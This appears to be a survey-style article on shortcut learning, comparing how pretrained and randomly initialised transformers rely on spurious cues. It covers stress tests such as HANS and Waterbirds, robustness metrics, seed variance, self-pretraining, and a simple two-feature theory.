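# Shortcut learning in pretrained and randomly initialised transformer models

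## Shortcuts, pretraining and the two meanings of "rare"

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to predict from a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with the task. For example, a bird species classifier may rely on the water behind the bird. The water is a cue, or spurious feature, while the bird's shape is the core feature, the one that determines the answer by the meaning of the task. Since about 2019, researchers have asked whether pretrained models, which are trained on a large body of general text or images before being trained on a task, rely on shortcuts less than randomly initialised models. The answer depends a good deal on how one defines a rare shortcut.

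### Two examples and a definition

The best-known example from text concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). From "The judge was paid by the actor" it follows that the actor paid the judge. A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, distinguished the two methods by swapping the nouns in the premise. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words, but the conclusion is now false. In MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs, they counted 2,158 training pairs in which full word overlap gave the right answer and 261 in which it gave the wrong one. Of the 261, 133 are weaker evidence against the overlap rule because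 the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not ("I don't care", "I care"). A model could handle these with a second crude rule about negation and keep the first.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, and all scored well on the ordinary test. On sentence pairs that break the overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, most accuracies fell below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. One of the four models was BERT, which Google had already pretrained on billions of words of general text. A year later, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) ran the same test in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* and found that larger pretrained models did much better.

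The usual example for images is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds. They put most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network averaged 97.3% accuracy, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. The same failure occurs with unedited photographs. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows a recognition system that finds cows on an alpine pasture but misses or mislabels them on a beach.

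Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave shortcut learning its usual definition in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on fresh data from the same source, but fails when conditions change, while the intended rule still works. In their toy demonstration, a network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the right feature, so a person had to decide that it was.

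A more formal version appears in *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers. Write Y for the label and A for some attribute of the input. The data contain a spurious correlation between a label y and an attribute value a when

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y),

that is, when knowing the attribute changes the odds of the label. Taken alone, the inequality also holds for the word "excellent" in a positive review, so the judgement that an attribute is irrelevant has to come from outside the formula. And a correlation in the data does not yet make a shortcut in the model, which may rely on only a few of the correlated attributes. Where a model does lean too heavily on one, it can be accurate on average and no better than guessing on data where the cue is absent or reversed, as *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) puts it.

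### Transformers and their starting weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, for machine translation. A transformer turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention calculates how much weight each position in the text should give every other position, and mixes in their contents accordingly. "Doctor" can therefore directly affect how the model processes "paid", however many words separate them. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to images by cutting each image into small square patches and treating each patch as a word.

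What a transformer computes depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers in its layers. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million of them. Training from scratch starts with random weights (random initialisation) and adjusts them using only the task's labelled examples. Pretraining adds a stage before this. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained the model on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the word pieces, hid most of these, and trained the network to predict the originals from the surrounding text, which needs no human labels.

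Fine-tuning then starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts all of them on labelled examples of the task. The only new part is an output layer, whose weights start at random. For a task with two labels, this layer adds 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights to the smaller BERT's 110 million pretrained ones.

A transformer trained from scratch on a modest dataset is often a weak model. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their transformer scored a few percentage points below older image networks of similar size when trained only on the 1.3 million pictures of ImageNet without strong regularisation. After pretraining on 14 million to 300 million pictures, it matched or beat them. So when a pretrained model does better on examples where a shortcut fails, part of the gain may come from its being a better model overall.

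### A rare cue or rare counterexamples

"Rare spurious correlation" could describe either of two datasets. Both contain 10,000 labelled reviews, half positive and half negative, and in both, some reviews carry a tag, such as "#weekend", that has no bearing on the reviewer's opinion.

"Rare" can describe either the cue or its counterexamples, which are the reviews in which the cue points to the wrong label. The cue is rare if, for example, the tag appears in ten reviews, all of them positive. The cue is common but its counterexamples are rare if the tag appears in nearly all the positive reviews and hardly any negative ones, with 100 exceptions in all.

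| | Tagged, positive | Tagged, negative | Untagged, positive | Untagged, negative | Accuracy of the rule "positive if tagged, otherwise negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cue | 10 | 0 | 4,990 | 5,000 | 50.1% |
| Rare counterexamples | 4,950 | 50 | 50 | 4,950 | 99.0% |

The two rows are nearly the same under the formal definition. The probability that a review with the tag has a positive label is 1.00 in the top row and 0.99 in the bottom row, compared with 0.50 for reviews overall. The rows differ in how many reviews carry the tag and in how much a model gains by using it.

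A model gains almost nothing from learning the rare cue, the tag "#weekend", but it may learn it anyway because all ten training reviews with the tag are positive. Ten examples are weak evidence. A word of that frequency with no connection to the label would appear only in positive reviews about once in 1,024 tries, so a collection with 5,000 such words would contain about five that did so by chance. The error is also hard to detect, because an ordinary test set of 1,000 reviews would include about one with the tag. It becomes visible when someone adds "#weekend" to a complaint and the model classifies it as positive. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) found that one to three planted examples among 50,000 or more can be enough for an image network to learn a spurious cue. They also cite a real case in which a training set contained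 a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the resulting classifier raised the probability of "Tony Blair" for any picture with a pink background.

When counterexamples are rare, training instead favours the shortcut. The tag alone gives 99% accuracy, more than a model would get by reading the reviews properly and classifying 95% of them correctly. Only 100 of the 10,000 reviews contradict the tag, and the model may not learn from them. The tag rule scores 50% on a test set in which half the reviews break the pattern, and zero on one made up entirely of exceptions. Counterexamples are also rare in MNLI, in Waterbirds, and in the datasets from which Tu and colleagues deleted them to see what pretrained models would do without them.

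In the extreme case, the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes such a set of 4,038 examples, drawn from real restaurant reviews and filtered so that every positive review mentions "ambiance" and no negative one does. Sentiment and the presence of that word predict the labels equally well in this set, so a model cannot learn from it which rule is right.

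A model can do well on one of these datasets and badly on the other. A coarse learner might ignore any feature found in fewer than 50 training reviews and predict from the single best remaining feature. It would never use the tag when only ten reviews carry it, but when the tag is common, it would use nothing else and get all 100 exceptions wrong. A quick learner that generalises from every small cluster of examples would learn from the 100 exceptions to rely on the text over the tag. It would just as readily learn from the ten tagged reviews that "#weekend" means praise.

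A network has to learn something general from the exceptions, because memorising them does not help it classify new ones. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but its test accuracy on its worst group was only 60.0%.

If pretraining mainly helps a model learn faster from a few examples, it should help when counterexamples are rare but could hurt when the cue is rare. If it mainly makes the core feature easier to use from the start, it might help in both cases. Either way, a good result on one kind of dataset is no evidence about the other, and papers that report general "robustness to spurious correlations" do not always specify which kind they tested.

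### Where the hope came from

The idea that pretraining protects against shortcuts grew out of broader work on robustness. In 2018 Kaiming He and colleagues argued that pretraining on ImageNet only speeds up training, and that networks trained from scratch eventually reach the same accuracy. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, replied that pretraining does make networks more robust. Their pretrained networks coped better with wrong labels, adversarial changes to the images and classes with few examples. In the most imbalanced setting on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the error fell from 26.0% to 8.8%. But these were convolutional networks, an older design than the transformer, and no experiment tested a shortcut. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*,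 trained models to rate how similar two image captions are and tested them on video captions. The score of an older recurrent network dropped from 75.7 to 38.3, while RoBERTa, which is BERT's design pretrained on more text, stayed at 94. But the comparison included no transformer trained from scratch, so design and pretraining changed together, and the paper warns that pretrained transformers can rely heavily on spurious cues. Geirhos and colleagues offered indirect support the same month. They argued that a network's architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method jointly determine which rule it learns easily, so pretraining could make the core feature the easy one. They also wrote that the unsupervised training behind BERT and its contemporary GPT-2 had not solved the problem of shortcut learning.

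None of this early work compared a pretrained transformer with the same transformer started from random weights on a known shortcut. Testing both meanings of "rare" takes two such comparisons. For the rare cue, both models train on data with the cue planted in a handful of examples. The experimenter then measures how much more often adding the cue to a new example moves the prediction towards the cue's label than it does in models that never saw the cue. For rare counterexamples, both models train on data in which the cue is common, and the experimenter varies the number of exceptions and measures accuracy where the cue is misleading. The pretrained model is likely to have higher ordinary accuracy in both comparisons, and the experimenter has to account for that before crediting pretraining with any special resistance to shortcuts.

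## How reliance on a shortcut is measured

Because a shortcut also works on an ordinary test set, researchers use stress tests, in which relying on the shortcut produces errors. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to make one. Testers can split an ordinary test set by some feature and score each part, assemble new test data in which the feature no longer goes with the label, or change a single input and see whether the model's answer changes. The resulting scores are easy to confuse, because a model that relies entirely on the shortcut scores 50% on one of the tests below, about 31% on another and zero on a third.

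### Four stress tests

McCoy and colleagues used HANS, a set of sentence pairs, to test the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. The "subsequence" version requires the words of the hypothesis to appear consecutively in the premise, and the "constituent" version requires them to form a complete grammatical unit there. The constituent version fails on "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", which contains the clause "the actor slept" but does not imply it. For each of the three versions, they wrote five sentence templates in which the rule gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd.

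MNLI has three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral), but HANS has only two, so McCoy and colleagues counted both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "not entailed". Half of the HANS pairs are entailed, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 100% on that half, 0% on the other and 50% overall. Random guessing would also score about 50%, so the overall score is hard to interpret without the score on the half where the rule fails.

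PAWS-QQP does the same for paraphrases. It is built from QQP, a dataset of about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, in which a model has to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing. In about 1,000 of these pairs, both questions contain exactly the same words, and only 20% of those pairs are not paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, produced more counterexamples by swapping words of the same type within a question and using a language model to select the fluent results. They kept only the pairs on which at least four of five human judges agreed. One item, which Tu and colleagues quote, pairs "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" with "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

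Of the 12,665 pairs in PAWS-QQP, 31.3% are paraphrases. If the test portion has the same mix, a model that calls every pair a paraphrase scores about 31% and one that rejects every pair scores about 69%, so 50% is not a useful chance baseline. The test portion has only 677 pairs, which also makes the score imprecise. At 40% accuracy, the 95% margin of error from the choice of test pairs alone is ±3.7 points.

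For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used pictures of oceans, lakes, bamboo forests and broadleaf forests as backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land, such as a gull in a bamboo forest. In the validation and test sets, half of each kind of bird is on land and half on water, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure.

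CelebA consists of unedited photographs of celebrities. Sagawa and colleagues trained models to tell blond from dark hair, with gender as the cue. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. The researchers could not make more examples of this rare group, so it is also rare in the test set. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) used the same photographs for a different task, recognising grey hair. Of the 4,010 grey-haired people, 3,208 are men. Scores on the two tasks are not comparable, although both tasks are called CelebA.

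### Accuracy on the stress test and on the worst group

The simplest measure is the model's accuracy on a stress test. Suppose a model gets 96% of pairs right in the half of HANS where the overlap rule works and 28% in the half where it fails. Its overall accuracy is 62%, which looks a little better than guessing, but the 28% shows that it usually follows the rule. Both scores are needed because a model that had learned nothing and guessed would get 50% where the rule fails, and on that score alone would seem less reliant on the shortcut than the first model.

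Worst-group accuracy divides the test set by label and cue and keeps the lowest score:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P(prediction = label | group g).

Waterbirds has four groups. Given the 56 waterbirds on land and the 95% rule, about 73% of the training images must be landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land. A model that scored 99% on both common groups, 75% on landbirds on water and 60% on waterbirds on land would have a worst-group accuracy of 60%. Its average would be 83% if each group counted equally, but almost 98% if the groups were weighted by their share of the training data, which is how Sagawa and colleagues calculate it. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that an ordinary network on Waterbirds averages 98.1% when groups are weighted by training share and 88.1% when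 they are weighted equally, and scores 70.7% on the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy mixes reliance on the cue with general ability. A model that scores 95% where the cue helps and 70% where it misleads has a better worst group than one that scores 80% and 65%, even though the cue changes its accuracy by 25 points rather than 15. The measure also works only for cues that someone has identified and labelled, and accuracy can vary within a group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one training method had slightly better worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds than the paper's own method, but its score dropped by about 34.7% when the mix of species in the smallest group changed. The smallest group has only 56 training images, so a few wrong labels could affect the results. The paper also includes results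 on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

### Adding or changing the cue

A more direct method is to change the cue and leave everything else as it was. The spurious score of Yang and colleagues does this for planted cues. Write f_c(x) for the probability that the model gives class c on input x, where c is the class that went with the cue in training. Then

spurious score = share of test items x for which f_c(x with the cue) − f_c(x) > ε.

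Yang and colleagues set ε to one divided by the number of classes, so with ten classes the probability has to rise by more than 0.1. Suppose adding the cue to five test images changes the probability of "airplane" from 0.02 to 0.31, from 0.01 to 0.95, from 0.40 to 0.45, from 0.05 to 0.12 and from 0.97 to 0.99. Only the first two of the five rises exceed 0.1, so the score is 40%.

The threshold ε excludes tiny numerical changes, and Yang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with other values. But a rise of 0.29 counts the same as a rise of 0.94, and an image whose probability is already above 0.9 can never count. With two classes, the same formula sets ε at 0.5, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.75 would not count even though it reverses the model's answer. Scores from tasks with different numbers of classes are therefore hard to compare. Networks trained without the cue serve as the baseline,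 because pasting a pattern over an image can disturb the prediction by itself. Yang and colleagues included such networks and repeated each measurement on five networks with different random seeds.

Ghosal and colleagues measured consistency instead. They pasted the same bird onto a water background and a land background, and checked whether the model gave both pictures the same label. They counted only pairs whose first picture the model classified correctly:

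consistency = (pairs with both pictures right) / (pairs with the first picture right).

If a model gets the first picture right in 80 of 100 pairs and keeps its answer in 72 of those, its consistency is 90%.

Consistency depends on which picture comes first. If a model classifies 95 of 100 birds correctly on their usual background, 62 on the unusual one and 60 on both, its consistency is 60/95, or 63%, starting from the usual background and 60/62, or 97%, starting from the unusual one. A model that calls everything a landbird has perfect consistency either way, so the figure is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. Ghosal and colleagues used 11,788 pairs, which is also the number of photographs in the entire bird collection used to make Waterbirds. Their pairs therefore probably include birds from the training set, which a model may have memorised.

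### Effective robustness

None of these measures removes the advantage of a model that is simply better at the task. Effective robustness is an attempt to do so. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced it as accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, calculate the prediction from models trained from scratch. They plot each model's ordinary accuracy against its accuracy on the shifted data and fit a straight line:

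Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b.

Φ⁻¹, the probit function, is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the ends of the scale, so that 98% and 99% are about eleven times as far apart as 50% and 51%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use it because the points then usually lie closer to a line. The effective robustness of a model M is its height above that line, converted back to ordinary percentages:

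ER(M) = shifted accuracy of M − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy of M) + b).

Suppose the fit gives a = 0.9 and b = −0.65. A model trained from scratch has an ordinary accuracy of 84.1%, for which Φ⁻¹ is 1.0, so the line predicts Φ(0.25), or about 60%, on the shifted data. A pretrained model has an ordinary accuracy of 93.3%, for which Φ⁻¹ is 1.5, so the line predicts Φ(0.70), or 75.8%. If the pretrained model scores 76%, it beats the other by 16 points, but its effective robustness is only 0.2 points. A model trained from scratch to the same ordinary accuracy would have almost all of the same advantage.

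A model can also have high effective robustness and be worse than the one it replaces. Suppose a change to the training lowers ordinary accuracy from 84.1% to 69.1% and shifted accuracy from 60% to 50%. The line predicts 42% shifted accuracy for the weaker model, so its effective robustness is 8 points. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore adds relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy, which is −10 points here.

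The method works only if a line fits the relationship between models' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on the stress test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied only shifts where one does. For ImageNet, they fitted the line to 78 models trained from scratch, but in some smaller experiments they had the computing power for only one design, so they used the same network at successive stages of training. That would not work for HANS. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stages of training with nearly the same MNLI accuracy therefore have many different HANS accuracies, so the height above the line has no clear meaning.

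### How much the random seed matters

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs. On the HANS pairs where the broad overlap rule fails, they scored between 5% and 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On pairs that swap subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer", "the lawyer visited the doctor"), they scored between 0% and 66%. Scores varied less on other parts of HANS, often because every model failed. On passive sentences, for instance, no model got more than 4% right.

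Chance may determine which of two kinds of solution a model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. They found that the models that use syntax and the models that follow word overlap lie in separate basins, or regions of low error in the space of possible weights. Both kinds of solution do equally well on MNLI, so training does not favour either.

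When the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, nearly one pair in four will differ by more than 20 points even though only the seed has changed. Averaging five runs for each starting point still leaves a margin of error of about 15 points on the difference. The problem is smaller for overall HANS accuracy, since half of that score is always close to 100%, but a single run is still poor evidence that one starting point is better than another.

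D'Amour and colleagues also tested the effect of the pretraining seed. They took five copies of the larger BERT that differed only in this seed and fine-tuned each one 20 times on MNLI. Ordinary accuracy again stayed within about a point, from 83.4% to 84.4%. They then calculated an F statistic, which compares the variation between the five copies with the variation among fine-tunings of the same copy and would be close to 1 if the copies were interchangeable. It was 4.95 for HANS and as high as 25.11 for a test with spelling errors. The rank correlation between accuracy on MNLI and accuracy on HANS was only 0.07, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score is little better than choosing at random for performance on HANS. HANS scores were also nearly unrelated to scores on the other stress tests, so it is risky to describe a model as robust in general.

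D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one set of trained weights, not an architecture or a learning method. Comparisons between pretrained and randomly initialised models are therefore unbalanced, because five runs from scratch use five different starting points, while five fine-tunings of the public BERT all use the same one. An F statistic of 4.95 with 20 fine-tuning runs per pretrained copy implies that the pretraining seed adds about 0.4 times as much spread as the fine-tuning seed, measured in standard deviations. More fine-tunings of the same copy would not average out the pretraining seed's effect.

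On image datasets, too, stress-test scores vary more between runs than ordinary scores. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, average accuracy varies by 0.20 points on Waterbirds and 0.12 on CelebA, while worst-group accuracy varies by 3.32 and 5.30. Some of this kind of variation comes from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much for an ordinary paraphrase task, using 1,000 fine-tunings each of the smaller and the larger BERT. The measured standard deviations were 0.80 and 2.24 points respectively, and the estimates for an unlimited test set were 0.21 and 2.08. Nearly all of the larger model's variation would therefore remain with an unlimited test set, and larger pretrained models may need more runs than smaller ones.

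### What a fair comparison holds equal

Tu and colleagues trained BERT from both random and pretrained weights, using the same learning rate, up to 20 passes through the data and five seeds for each. The pretrained model reached 84.5% on MNLI and the randomly initialised one 67.9%. Effective robustness can correct for such a gap if a line fits the relationship between models' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on the shifted test set. Otherwise, the experimenter can reduce the pretrained model's labelled examples until the ordinary accuracies match, but this also leaves it fewer counterexamples to the shortcut to learn from.

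Stopping the stronger model early is a worse way to match the two models, because reliance on a cue changes during training. After one pass through the Waterbirds images, Sagawa and colleagues' network had an average accuracy of 93.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, rising to 60.0% after 300 passes. On CelebA, average accuracy hardly changed, from 94.6% after one pass to 94.8% after 50, while worst-group accuracy rose from 25.0% to 41.1%. Training both models for the same number of passes may also be unfair, because a randomly initialised network has more to learn. It is safer to train both until accuracy on the rare group stops improving, and to report accuracy throughout training.

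Identical settings can also suit a pretrained model better than a randomly initialised one. Tu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is usual for fine-tuning BERT, but a network that starts from random weights may well need a larger one. Other settings can affect the worst group far more than the average. When Sagawa and colleagues greatly increased the penalty on large weights, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by less than 2 points, but worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. Researchers should therefore search for settings separately for each starting point, using the same number of trials and the same rule for choosing the best settings. Some choose the settings with the best average validation accuracy, while others use worst-group validation accuracy, which requires labels for the cue and favours models that don't rely on it.

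Finally, the two models were trained on different amounts of data. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), changing only the size of a training set, not its make-up, leaves effective robustness on natural image shifts unchanged, so more data of the same kind would not necessarily close the gap. But a pretrained model was also trained on a great deal of other material, some of which may contradict the shortcut, and some of which may include the test items. It was also trained at length to predict hidden parts of its input. Comparing it with a randomly initialised model cannot show which of these made the difference.

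### Pretraining on the task's own data

Self-pretraining separates the effect of the pretraining exercise from the effect of outside data. The model starts from random weights and first learns to fill in hidden parts of the task's own training inputs, without their labels. It then trains on the same inputs with labels. Any advantage over a randomly initialised model that skips the first step comes from the pretraining exercise, because the self-pretrained model has seen no outside data.

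*Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (Krishna, Garg and colleagues, 2022) compares four versions of ELECTRA on ten text datasets. ELECTRA is a relative of BERT that learns by spotting which words another network has filled in. One version starts from random weights, one is pretrained on the task's own text (self-pretraining), one is pretrained on a Wikipedia sample of the same size, and one is the standard model, pretrained on Wikipedia and books. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test data, in per cent.

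| Task | Random start | Self-pretrained | Same-size Wikipedia sample | Standard pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 65.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 82.3 |
| QQP | 82.9 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 |
| PAWS (Wikipedia) | 50.0 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |

Krishna and colleagues express the benefit of self-pretraining as a share of what standard pretraining adds. For MNLI this is (78.4 − 65.5) / (82.3 − 65.5), or 77%. The average over the ten datasets is 104%, so on these tasks a small model gained as much from its own training text as from a far larger outside collection. The PAWS row is the most relevant to shortcuts. Telling these pairs apart depends on word order, and the randomly initialised model never got beyond 50%, even though its training data contained many examples that contradict the overlap rule. With self-pretraining it learned the task almost perfectly. Someone comparing only the randomly initialised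 and standard models would have attributed this gain to the books and Wikipedia, which it did not require.

Amos, Berant and Gupta, in *Never Train from Scratch*, found the same on Long Range Arena, six tasks with inputs thousands of symbols long. Self-pretraining raised a transformer's average accuracy from 53.7% to 81.3%. The extra training time does not explain this, because the runs from scratch had continued until validation accuracy stopped improving, and self-pretraining still brought significant gains when both versions used the same amount of computing. A larger transformer trailed a rival architecture called S4 by 12 points when both started from random weights, but by less than one point when both were self-pretrained.

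These results all come from ordinary test data, and models with similar accuracy can differ in how much they rely on a cue. Krishna and colleagues found that a self-pretrained model and a standard one make different mistakes more often than two models with the same kind of pretraining do. Measuring reliance on shortcuts with this control therefore requires a stress test. The control also has a weakness, because the task's inputs contain the cue even without their labels. In Waterbirds images, for example, waterbirds appear mostly on water, so a model that learns to fill in hidden patches could link the two before it is given any labels. An equally large sample of outside data, like the Wikipedia sample in the table, controls for the quantity of pretraining data without this problem.

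## Theory: how starting weights affect which feature a model learns

When several sets of weights fit the training data equally well, the starting weights determine which set training reaches. Pretraining changes the starting weights, so it could change whether a model relies on a shortcut. A toy model with only two features is small enough for us to work out this effect exactly.

### A model with two features

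Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core feature always equals y. The cue equals 3y, except in a share p of the examples, the counterexamples, where it equals −3y. The factor of 3 makes the cue the stronger signal, like a background that fills most of a photograph. The model has one weight per feature and outputs

f = w₁ · core + w₂ · cue.

Its answer is the sign of f. By symmetry it is enough to follow the examples with y = 1. On these the output should be 1, and it is w₁ + 3w₂ for ordinary examples and w₁ − 3w₂ for counterexamples. The squared loss is

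L = ½(1 − p)(1 − w₁ − 3w₂)² + ½p(1 − w₁ + 3w₂)².

Gradient flow is training with infinitely small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Here it gives

dw₁/dt = 1 − w₁ − 3(1 − 2p)w₂

dw₂/dt = 3(1 − 2p)(1 − w₁) − 9w₂.

With no counterexamples (p = 0), the second line is three times the first. The weights therefore move in a straight line, three units of w₂ for each unit of w₁, and stop when w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. Every pair of weights that satisfies this equation fits the data perfectly, including (1, 0), which uses only the core feature, and (0, ⅓), which uses only the cue.

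From (0, 0), training ends at (0.1, 0.3), and the output on a counterexample is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is wrong. From (0.8, 0), where the core feature already produces most of the required output, training ends at (0.82, 0.06), and the output on a counterexample is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, which is right. If the cue's weight starts at zero, the model gets counterexamples right only if the core weight starts above 4/9.

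Starting with some weight already on the cue is worse. Training from (0.5, 0) ends at (0.55, 0.15), which classifies counterexamples correctly, but training from (0.5, 0.2) ends at (0.49, 0.17), which narrowly misclassifies them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved a related result for logistic regression.

Fine-tuning usually starts with a new output layer, which has no learned weight on the core feature. But pretraining can also change the size of the features that this layer receives. If the core feature arrived as 3y and the cue as y, training from weights of (0, 0) would end at (0.3, 0.1), and the output on counterexamples would be 0.8.

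### Rare counterexamples and training time

If 1% of the examples are counterexamples, only (1, 0) fits both kinds of example, so training ends there from any start, but slowly. The distance from (1, 0) shrinks at two rates, which are the eigenvalues of the matrix with rows (1, 2.94) and (2.94, 9), about 9.96 and 0.036. The model fits the ordinary examples at the fast rate and moves weight from the cue to the core feature at the slow rate. After the fast phase, the output on counterexamples is about 1 − 1.79e^(−0.036t) when training starts at (0, 0) and 1 − 0.36e^(−0.036t) when it starts at (0.8, 0).

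| Training time t | Output on counterexamples, start (0, 0) | Output on counterexamples, start (0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.65 |
| 10 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The model that starts from zero fits 99% of the data almost perfectly by t = 0.5, but it gets the counterexamples, which make up the other 1%, wrong until about t = 16. The slow rate is roughly 3.6p, so when counterexamples are ten times rarer, the model gets them wrong for about ten times as long, until t = 163.

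An experimenter who stopped at t = 10 would conclude that the better start makes a model robust, but by t = 100 the difference has almost disappeared. The late rise in BERT's accuracy on HANS that Tu and colleagues observed is a similar delay.

The example overstates the benefit of long training, because its model can fit the counterexamples only by no longer relying on the cue. A large network can memorise them instead. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, as they did at p = 0, so the starting weights matter again, however long training lasts.

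### A rare cue

Suppose instead that the cue appears in only a share q of the examples, always with the label +1, and is zero everywhere else. The examples without it put no pressure on its weight. With c for the size of the cue when present, and r for the average error the model still makes on the examples that carry it, the push on the weight is

dw₂/dt = q · c · r.

Ten of the 10,000 reviews carry the tag "#weekend", so q is 0.001. The push is therefore weak from the start, and it disappears if the model learns to get those ten reviews right from their text. Yang and colleagues also analysed a linear model of a rare cue.

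This gives two opposing predictions about pretraining. A pretrained model reads the text better, which leaves less error for the tag to reduce, so it should rely on the tag less. But it also learns faster from few examples, perhaps because its internal representation makes the tag stand out more (a larger c), so it should pick up the tag sooner.

A pretrained model can rely on the tag more than a model trained from scratch early in training, and less later. If the text alone leaves an error r₀ on the tagged reviews and the other weights are held fixed, adding the tag to a review raises the output by r₀(1 − e^(−qc²t)). As an invented example, let r₀ = 0.4 and c = 1 for the model trained from scratch, and r₀ = 0.1 and c = 3 for the pretrained one. At t = 100, the tag raises the output by 0.04 in the model trained from scratch and by 0.06 in the pretrained one. At t = 1,000, it raises the output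 by 0.25 and 0.10 respectively. The theory therefore does not determine whether pretraining increases or decreases reliance on the tag. The example also shows that longer training, which helped when counterexamples were rare, can strengthen a rare cue.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features over more complex ones. "Simple" has several definitions. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature simple if it lies in a direction along which the data vary a lot. The paper studies linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the internal representation of a network, often a pretrained one.

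Logistic regression trained by gradient descent on separable data approaches the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still gives every training example an output of at least 1 in the right direction. The two-feature model does the same at p = 0, since (0.1, 0.3) is the perfect fit closest to zero. A large feature needs only a small weight, so it is cheap to use. Holstege and colleagues show that the classifier in effect minimises

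Σ v_k² / λ_k,

where λ_k is the variance of the data along direction k and v_k is the weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. The larger the variance, the smaller the penalty.

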